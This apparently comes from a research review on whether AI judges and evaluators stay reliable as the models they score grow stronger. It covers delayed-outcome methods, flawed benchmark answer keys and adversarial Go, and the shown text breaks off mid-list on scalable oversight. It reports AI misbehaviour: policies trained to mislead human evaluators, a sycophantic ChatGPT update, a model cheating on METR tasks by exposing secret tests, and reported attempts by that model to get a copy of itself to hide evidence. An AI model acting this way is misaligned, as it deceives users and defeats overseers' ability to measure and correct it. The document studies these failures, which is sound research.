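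The re-examination also has gaps. Chandna's group had little computing power, and each long-context run took about three days on eight specialised processors. They reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They did not retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have pushed the policy towards dense, unreadable code. Even so, they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

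The original team replied that the conditions were realistic, arguing that many developers shorten training inputs to save computing power and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates a person with no time to check a long document. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but grant that people may disagree about where intention begins. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never explained these choices. An appendix lists what the reward model received, and the story is not included, but a reader could easily overlook the omission.

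The reply is somewhat convincing about the reward model, because a study of superhuman policies needs a judge that cannot check the answers, much like the support company's engineers reading advice they cannot trace. It is much less convincing about the policy. A superhuman policy would know more than its evaluators, whereas this one usually lacked the information to answer at all. In those cases it could not learn to be right, so it could only learn to persuade.

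None of the runs on the reading task gave the full story to the policy while withholding it from the reward model. That setup would be the closest match to training a superhuman policy, because the policy could find the right answer but the reward model could not verify it. The policy might learn to answer correctly if honest arguments tend to sound more convincing than invented ones, but if both sound equally convincing, the reward would not favor correct answers. The existing runs do not show which would happen.

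Nobody has disputed the human evaluators' verdicts. After the training, people accepted many more wrong answers, even though they had the full story and could earn money by being right. So a policy trained with a reward model that never received the story can learn to produce arguments that fool people who have it. The claim that standard training produces this effect has not survived the re-examination, at least on the reading task. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in live products trained on users' feedback, which differs from feedback by paid annotators.

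### How far the tested gaps reach

The gaps between evaluator and policy in these experiments are all modest. Singh's strong models got 42–50% of the mathematics problems and 56–69% of the multiple-choice questions right, and people already knew the answers to all of them. Sun's evaluators had to generalize from level 3 to level 5 of a school competition. In the reading study, most of the gap came from a time limit. The evaluators had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes an ordinary reader about 15. The correct answers came from other people who had no time limit, so the evaluators could have closed the gap by taking longer. By contrast, an engineer who doesn't understand an interaction between eleven settings may not understand it after a week.

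The experiments also cover only tasks with known answers, where developers least need a judge. A judge's success in generalizing from one kind of mathematics problem to another is weak evidence that it can evaluate advice, research plans or long reports. The reward model results in *Generalization Analogies* suggest that generalization is harder when quality is less clear-cut.

Researchers could make the experiments more demanding without a superhuman policy. They could train a judge on the oldest of five or six generations of models, then use the answer keys for later generations only to measure how the judge's accuracy changes from one generation to the next. This would show whether the losses in accuracy accumulate or level off. They could also let each new generation train against the frozen judge, which would combine the growing gap in ability with optimisation pressure. These experiments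 could still test the judge only up to the last generation whose answers people can mark.

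## Studies of outcomes that arrive late

Real-world outcomes can show whether a policy was right, even without an answer key or an evaluator who understands the answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* includes observable consequences, such as whether a program runs or who wins a game, among the rewards that don't require people to judge each new attempt. A program runs in seconds, but many of the outcomes people care about take months or years.

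### How old the evidence is when it arrives

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. If a company waits a year to see whether customers renew their contracts, the lead will therefore have changed about seven times before it gets results for its model.

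This count includes every developer, so it overstates how often models change for a company that stays with one supplier. But GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all followed GPT-5 within nine months, so a year-old result would still be several versions out of date.

How much the models have improved matters more than how many there have been. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra has the top score, 166, in Epoch AI's September 2026 listing. If the support company had begun using GPT-5 on its release day and measured renewals a year later, it would have had its first results a few weeks before Astra came out. It would then have had to decide whether a judge that predicted renewals for a model scoring 150 would also predict them for one scoring 166.

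A company that collects late results every month can still track whether its judge's scores have stayed correlated with renewals from one generation of models to the next. But this record is always a year behind the model in use, and Singh's group found that judges can lose accuracy in a single generation.

Researchers have tried to avoid the delay by replaying past events, predicting late outcomes from early ones, testing judges before any outcome exists, and simulating the consequences.

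### Training on events that have already happened

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events that the model hasn't seen. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events that had already happened. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data.

1. They froze a collection of dated news articles at some past day and generated yes-or-no questions about events due to be settled later.
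2. The policy, Qwen3-32B, received only information from before that day, reasoned about the question and stated a probability.
3. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and decided whether the event had happened. It never saw the forecast, and the researchers discarded questions that it could not settle with high confidence.
4. The policy's reward was ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't, where p was its stated probability.

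This reward, called the log score, is highest on average when a policy reports the probability it actually believes. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a policy that says 60% averages −0.67, while one that exaggerates to 90% averages −0.98.

The 5,120 training questions had forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the events happened after the model's original training data ended. The test questions came from February 2025 onwards. The researchers generated 500 of them by the same method and took another 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

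The table gives two measures, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, generated questions |
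|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat an untrained one about seven times its size. The starting point was low, however, because always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The paper also has no comparison with a forecaster that always states how often such events happen. If 30% of the answers were yes, always saying 30% would score 0.21, so part of the gain may come from learning that most newsworthy possibilities don't come true.

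Gemini acts as a judge when it settles the questions, but the policy can't influence its decisions because Gemini isn't given the policy's work. Turtel and colleagues argue that Gemini's mistakes therefore only add noise, but this is true only if the mistakes are random. If Gemini tended to mark little-reported events as not having happened, the policy would learn to give such events low probabilities.

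The questions covered politics, economics and company news, with horizons from days to several weeks. The method assumes that the event turns out the same way whatever the policy outputs. This is true when the policy forecasts an election that has already happened, but not when it gives advice. The support company's records cover only the advice that customers received.

The company could still use its records to train the judge to forecast outcomes. It would show the judge each past conversation, ask it to estimate the chance that the customer came back within the week, and score the estimate against what happened. The judge would then learn from outcomes rather than from the staff's opinions, but only about the kinds of advice that earlier versions gave.

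Replay is also limited for long horizons. A five-year forecast can be checked today only if it starts from five years ago, and a current model's training data covers most of the time since, so the model could recall the answer instead of predicting it. A developer could train a model only on older text, but that would test the method on a model unlike the one it wants to use. Replay therefore works only for horizons shorter than the time since the model's training data ends, which for a new model is likely to be months.

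### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Economists face the same delay when they study schooling or job training, whose effects on earnings take decades to appear. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025, first circulated in 2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several early outcomes into a prediction of the late one. They use an older dataset that records the early and late outcomes, though not necessarily who received the treatment, and a newer one from an experiment in which only the early outcomes are known so far.

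The surrogate index is the average late outcome among people in the older data with the same early outcomes, S, and the same background characteristics, X:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where Y is the late outcome. The researcher computes the index for everyone in the experiment, and the estimated long-term effect is the difference between the treated and untreated groups' averages.

The support company might want to know whether a complaint stays solved for a year. In its past records, 80% of tickets closed on day one stayed solved that long, compared with 30% of other tickets. The old version closes 50% of tickets on day one and a new version closes 70%. The index predicts that 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55% of tickets will stay solved for a year with the old version, and 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65% with the new one.

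This prediction depends on two assumptions, besides the random assignment of customers to versions. The first, surrogacy, is Prentice's condition that tickets with the same result on day one have the same chance of lasting success whichever version handled them. Suppose the new version reaches 70% by closing extra tickets prematurely, and only 30% of those closures last. Success is then 0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 30 = 55%, the same as with the old version.

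The second assumption, comparability, which Persson's group also needed, is that early outcomes are related to later ones in the same way in the experiment as in the older data. If the company has since taken on customers with harder problems, closures might last only 60% of the time under either version. The success rate would then be 45% for the old version and 51% for the new one, a gain of 6 points instead of the predicted 10. Schultzberg's invented judge satisfied Prentice's condition in every experiment but still could not predict which changes help, because it violated comparability.

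Using several early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advertisement, which may predict purchases if the past data come from informative advertisements. Clickbait also brings clicks but doesn't make anyone want the product, so clicks alone would overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the website would reduce the error. The support company could likewise record whether the customer confirmed that the fix worked. If only 30% of past closures without confirmation lasted, the index would not credit the new version for its premature closures.

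This protection weakens when a policy trains on the index, because rewarding confirmed closures encourages it to press customers to confirm a fix before they have tried it.

The economists tested their method on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients, using a randomised trial with nine years of follow-up. They treated the Riverside site as the new experiment and pretended not to know its late outcomes. Three other sites supplied the older data, and the economists hid the record of who had received training there. In Riverside, the programme had raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

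An index built from one quarter of early outcomes gave an estimated effect of 1.1 points, and one built from six quarters gave 6.1. Simply treating the effect on employment in the first six quarters as the long-term effect gave a higher estimate, 11.7, because the programme's benefits faded.

A year and a half of data was used in place of nine years of data, which greatly shortens the wait for results from a training programme. But at the pace of Epoch AI's index, about eleven new models would take the lead in AI in a year and a half.

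This estimate depended heavily on the two assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4. Nobody can test the assumptions until the late outcomes arrive, because the older data lack the treatment and the newer data lack the outcome. Here the late outcomes were available, so the economists could check. Surrogacy held well with six quarters of data. Comparability failed a statistical test, but the violation was small enough to do little harm.

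Athey's group hopes that researchers will build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in many studies. This is reasonable for job-training programmes, which are similar enough to one another. But each new generation of AI models would need its own index, and the company could confirm that index only after the wait it was meant to avoid.

### Judging the reasoning before the outcome exists

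When even early outcomes are missing or uninformative, a developer can ask AI judges to assess the reasoning behind a decision. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examines when a judge's verdicts are consistent enough to report. It uses investment decisions, where the rationale is available at once but the returns may take years.

Four models each made 250 cryptocurrency trading decisions. For each decision, a model received 60 one-minute price records, the state of its portfolio and a set of limits, and wrote a rationale for its trades. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the 1,000 rationales from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. The researchers added 100 controls, half of them wordy, confident and wrong, and half correct but very short.

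They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily. It is 1 when two judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Before scoring, they decided to report a result normally if agreement was at least 0.4, only as a finding about the method if it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and not at all if it was lower.

Overall agreement was 0.72, and on five of the six dimensions it was between 0.60 and 0.94. On the sixth, whether the rationale took account of limits on cash and borrowing, it was 0.20, barely above the cut-off. The overall figure alone would have hidden this failure, which matters because a fund would especially want to know whether a model stays within those limits. Vague scoring instructions may be part of the cause. When the researchers rewrote them to require explicit arithmetic and had GPT-5.5 score 120 rationales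 again, the average score fell by 0.42 points and Claude lost first place on that dimension to Qwen3.

The judges gave the ordinary rationales an average score of 4.35. They correctly scored the wordy, wrong controls much lower, at 1.44, but they also gave the short, correct controls only 1.54, a penalty of 2.81 points. Chang and colleagues attribute this penalty to a threshold near 60 tokens, below which scores fall sharply.

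Their other figures make it unlikely that length alone caused the short controls' lower scores. Of Gemini's ordinary rationales, 84% were shorter than 60 tokens, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's. If being short lowered a rationale's score by 2.8 points, Gemini should have averaged more than two points below GPT-5.5, but their averages differed by only 0.009. The short controls also contained no hedging, and the judges may have marked them down for that, because one of the six dimensions scores how a rationale handles uncertainty. Whatever the cause, the judges gave correct and wrong decisions almost the same marks.

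Chang's group does not use experts as the ground truth. Experts have to wait for the returns just as the judges do, and they may disagree with one another or prefer a polished memo. The researchers therefore treat an expert panel as another measuring instrument that needs the same tests. This reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to the engineers at the support company. But it leaves nothing outside the judges to check the scores against. Judges can agree strongly and still share a mistake, as several did when they approved the deceptive policies in Liu's experiments.

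The researchers accept this and claim only to check the judge, not to show that it measures investment skill. A judge that fails their tests is a poor candidate for the job, but one that passes may still be wrong about which decisions make money. The test also involved no real delay, because it used past market prices and the later ones were already on record. Comparing the judge's scores with those later prices would have been informative, though returns over such short periods are mostly noise.

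### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

A customer who rates a conversation as soon as it ends must guess how things will turn out, and the model she is rating has just influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings teaches a model to raise expectations. They propose showing the evaluator a simulated outcome first, so that she judges in hindsight.

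The researchers tested this mainly in an invented online shop. A chatbot could see each product's price and features, while the customer had to ask. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and simulated what happened next, such as discovering that a television lacked the required 8K resolution. It also chose the better of two conversations, either before or after seeing the simulated outcome. The researchers trained small Llama models on these choices.

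The researchers could measure the customer's real benefit because they had built the shop. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the real benefit below zero. Training with simulated hindsight raised both.

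The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two of the trained chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about the same at the end of the conversation, so a company that validated its judge on immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between them.

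Liang's group makes the bolder claim that hindsight helps even when the simulator is inaccurate. The simulator predicts what follows from the customer's purchase without seeing what the chatbot said about it, so the chatbot can't get a better simulated outcome by lying about the television. This removes one incentive to mislead, but the chatbot will learn to steer customers towards whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will work. If it predicted that restarting a router fixes most faults, the support company's model would learn to recommend restarts that don't help, without lying to customers.

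This weakness did not show in the shop because the simulator only had to check whether a product had a feature, which it could look up in a table. To score advice about eleven interacting network settings, a simulator would have to predict an interaction that no engineer can trace. It would need roughly as much knowledge as the policy has, and someone would have to establish that its predictions were right.

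Liang and colleagues tested the trained chatbots with people, which is good evidence about how they perform in the shop setting, but they did not test a simulator against consequences that nobody knew beforehand. They note that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation.

The company could score a simulator as Turtel's group scored forecasts, by having it predict the outcomes of past advice. But a simulator is in effect another AI judge. It would be validated only on advice from older models, and the company would have to decide whether it still worked for a newer one.

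### Noise, other causes, and harm that comes first

A company that waits for the real outcome may still learn little from it. For example, an investment model might have a true average advantage over the market of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The company would need about 70 years of results to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage at the 5% significance level. Making more trades each year helps only if they are largely independent, but investments in one market tend to rise and fall together.

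Effects can also shrink while a company waits. The Californian programme raised employment by 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters but by only 6.4 over nine years. If individual results vary equally in both periods, detecting the smaller effect takes more than three times as many people.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't ensure that they keep receiving different versions for a year. If the support company upgrades everyone to version eight after two months, the renewal rates will reflect ten months of version eight and later versions. To learn the effect of version seven over a year, the company must keep one group of customers on it throughout. Few companies with a competitive product would withhold every improvement from those customers for long. The alternative is to credit each version with a share of the final result, which requires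 assumptions much like those behind the surrogate index.

People also act on forecasts, as doctors do when they treat a persistent tumour more aggressively. If staff offer a discount to a customer the judge expects to leave, and she stays, the records will count a possibly correct forecast as a mistake. Turtel's group avoided this by training on events that were already over, but did not test a forecaster in use.

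Some harm will happen before the outcome is known. Suppose the company holds 5,000 conversations a day and one reply in a thousand contains advice that leaves a customer's network open to attack a year later. About 1,800 customers will have received that advice before the first attack reveals the problem, and the company may be unable to undo the damage. Random audits don't shorten the delay, because they have to wait for the same outcome. Late evidence is enough on its own only when no single mistake does lasting damage, a condition that writers on scalable oversight call low stakes.

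The company could limit the harm by giving the new version to a small group until the results come in, but a small group can easily miss a rare problem. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, a trial of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no harmful reply. The company would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one, and it would still have to wait a year and then connect the attack to the advice.

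## Cases where AI systems have outrun the checks on them

The experiments described so far deliberately paired weak checks with strong policies, but similar mismatches have also arisen unplanned in a live product, on public benchmarks and in mathematics. These cases have no control groups, and in several the developer is reporting on itself, so they cannot be used to estimate error rates. They can show which checks failed, who noticed, and whether noticing the failure required someone able to judge the work.

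### A product update that users liked

In Liang's invented shop, people rated a misleading chatbot as highly as an honest one until they learned what they had bought. OpenAI had a similar experience with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks the update had passed.

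The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, so the testers had no test results to support their impression. OpenAI relied on the positive results over the testers' concerns.

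The A/B test could not have exposed the fault, because it measured users' immediate approval, as did the new reward. Ordinary people noticed once the model was in wide use, since anyone can see that a reply praising a terrible plan is bad. Subtler flattery might have lasted longer. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns of this kind block a release even when the measurements look good. One case can't show how often testers' doubts are right, because the public doesn't hear about doubts when a release goes well.

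### Answer keys with errors in them

In 2026, audits found serious errors in three widely used answer keys, even though a key looks like the safest criterion because marking against it requires no judgment.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians, and a program compares each submitted answer with the stored one. Epoch AI runs it with funding from OpenAI, which has access to part of the set. In May 2026, Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. By 12 June the figure was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* and changelog.

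Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the correction raised every model's score but hardly changed their order. Both effects would follow if the errors fell equally on easy and hard problems and a wrong key always rejected a right answer. A model able to solve 10% of the problems would then score 5.8%, about 4 points too low, while a model able to solve 90% would score 52%, 38 points too low. Their order stays the same, but the error grows with the model's ability. A key can therefore be good enough to compare weak models and still be a bad reward for a strong one, because it would mark about two in five of the strong model's right answers wrong.

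SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code containing it, and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates. When progress slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the benchmark.

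OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and a second team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function by a particular name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

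That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would have scored 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, which left developers little room to measure further improvement.

The scores were also too high because models remembered details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. OpenAI could recognise GPT-5.2's successes as suspicious only because engineers had already studied those tasks.

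OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

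The best model scored 80.3%, so it failed 144 tasks. Even if all 144 were among the 200 that the agents and the researcher rejected as broken, it must have passed the other 56. Some broken tasks therefore accept wrong or lucky answers, a fault that a policy in training could exploit. The AI auditors were weakest at finding this fault. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review did so in only 4.1%. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find such tests because it looked only at problems that a model tended to fail.

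In two of the three audits, models did the first search and people confirmed what they found. Other groups report the same division of labour. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises a project called BenchGuard, whose AI auditors caught defects that expert reviewers had missed, for under $15 a run. This helps keep a criterion sound as policies improve, because a stronger model can find faults that the criterion's makers overlooked, and people can often confirm a fault more easily than they can find it. But reviewers still have to check the findings themselves. If they simply adopted whatever answer the strongest models agreed on, the answer key would gradually become a record of those models' answers, and a judge validated against it would be tested for agreement with models like itself.

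### A score that depends on how cheating is counted

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, but automatic scoring broke down because the model often cheated. On one task, for example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depends on how those attempts are treated (METR, 2026).

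| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and each depends on a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task, while counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the cheats leaves no data on several of the long tasks that would be most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals from scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in capabilities, so it was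 relying on what earlier models had led it to expect.

A reviewer could catch these exploits by seeing that the model had gone looking for the tests, without knowing whether its solution was any good. But this works only as long as the cheating is visible. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it thought OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught worse tendencies too. It also said it would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. The worry has some basis, since OpenAI's own incident reports included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

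A fall in detected cheating from one model version to the next does not prove that the newer model cheats less. METR says that, before release, outside testers need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell an honest model from one that hides its cheating better. Its own access came with a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

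### Research that experts could still judge

Expert review is the most expensive check, and it works well as long as the work is within the experts' ability to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to write a paper, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. A researcher who had worked on the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

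The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, from literature searches to hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent failed to detect a change in a model's input data after trying several methods, and argued from this that the model's internals offered no usable signal. A second run of that question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different software setup, had much the same faults.

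The agents also had AI judges: a separate copy of the model reviewed each draft as a strict referee, and outside AI tools gave further opinions. The internal referee agreed with the experts that the work fell short, never accepting a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, but it was more lenient and mostly returned weak rejections. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. The AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the experts but mixed them with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over. The support company would have the same problem if its judge listed a spelling mistake alongside a dangerous instruction.

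Because both papers were bad, the experiment cannot show whether the AI referee can recognise a good one. A judge that rejected everything would have done equally well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The experts may also have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The group has published the reviews and invited other specialists to examine them, and the objections are specific enough that bias is unlikely to explain two such low scores.

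The experts were judging in nearly ideal conditions, since they had two papers to review and had spent months on the same questions. Normal reviewing is far noisier. Kirgis's group notes that NeurIPS has twice had two committees assess the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A judge validated against ordinary reviews would be validated against inconsistent decisions, even on work that people understand.

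### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that strained even expert review. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the faults in an internal audit, and cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were published without full verification.

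Outside readers struggled to assess OpenAI's results. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said he would have binned it as a journal editor. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, and it replied that the proof was a serious hallucination. Neither verdict settles whether the mathematics is right, because a reader who cannot follow a proof cannot refute it, and GPT-5.6 Sol was acting as an AI judge of a model probably stronger than itself.

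For many of the results there is a better check. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to follow:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean.
2. Someone, or some model, writes a proof in Lean.
3. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the earlier results and a few basic axioms. If one step does not follow, it rejects the proof.

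The kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of its length or author. If a sign error broke a step, the proof would fail. So a person who could never have found the proof, or even read it, can rely on the theorem after checking only that the proof adds no axioms of its own and that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

People still have to judge whether a theorem's formal statement matches what was intended. If a mistake makes the theorem's conditions contradict each other, nothing satisfies them, and a proof that everything satisfying them has some property is correct but worthless. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. Any number divided by zero is zero in Lean, and so is 3 − 5 in the natural numbers, so a statement can be true for a reason its author didn't intend. When Epoch AI assembled 68 open problems to test models, people at another project had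 already formalised 50 of the statements, and Epoch AI had an AI formalise the other 18. Epoch AI found no errors in a first review but warned that its staff are not Lean experts.

The risk is greater when one model writes both the statement and the proof. For OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument. If a developer rewarded a policy for every theorem that Lean accepted and let it word the statements, the policy could raise its score by stating easier theorems. A developer can prevent this by having people settle the statement before giving it to the policy.

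Lean also cannot tell whether a result is new, important or honestly credited. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of those ten results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. And a formal proof has to exist before anyone can check it. Only about 42% of the main results in the October release had one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). (The match with FrontierMath's 42% is a coincidence.)

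The rest depend on readers, who are slow and scarce. First Proof, a challenge in which AI systems attempt research-level problems, used two or three referees for each of the ten questions in its second batch, according to Harvard FAS. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 reports. Developers can't reliably do this work themselves. In the challenge's earlier round, OpenAI was confident in one proof but judged it incorrect after experts commented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

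Formal proof is still the best evidence in these cases that a criterion can stay reliable when applied to a superhuman policy. A developer could also use it to validate an AI judge on proofs that no person could assess, by having the judge mark ordinary written proofs, formalising them afterwards, and counting how often the judge was right. But arguments that are easy to formalise may differ from the others, and most work outside mathematics and software has no formal statement to prove. Before Lean could certify the support company's network advice, someone would have to describe every customer's network, and what counts as a repair, in exact terms.

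### Programs that win, until the opponent changes

The rules of Go define winning precisely, and by that measure KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The published version reports that this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

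The opponent that beat KataGo was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by exploiting a blind spot. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. People who studied the games learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat top programs.

KataGo's loss was obvious without expert judgement, but exposing its weaknesses took an opponent that searched for them. All its earlier wins came against opponents that were simply trying to play well. A policy trained on an AI judge's score searches for the judge's weaknesses in much the same way.

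Repairs have been disappointing. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: extra training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted the attacks their makers already knew, but newly trained attackers beat all the defended programs, mostly with variations on the ring. Had the researchers tested only the old attacks, they would have reported some successful defences. They found the remaining weaknesses because they could train new attackers and see within minutes who had won. Nobody can run such a test on a research paper, or on advice whose effects take a year to appear.

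## Scalable oversight as a way to keep a judge certified

The Go researchers could keep testing their defences because the rules determined who won each game. For tasks without such rules, many researchers hope to strengthen the evaluators as policies improve, so that someone can always measure the criterion. This work is called scalable oversight, the search for methods that would let weaker evaluators, human or machine, reliably supervise stronger models.

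For an AI judge, the hope works like a proof by induction:

1. People validate a judge on a policy whose work they can still assess.
2. They use that policy, which they now trust, as an assistant in assessing a slightly stronger one.
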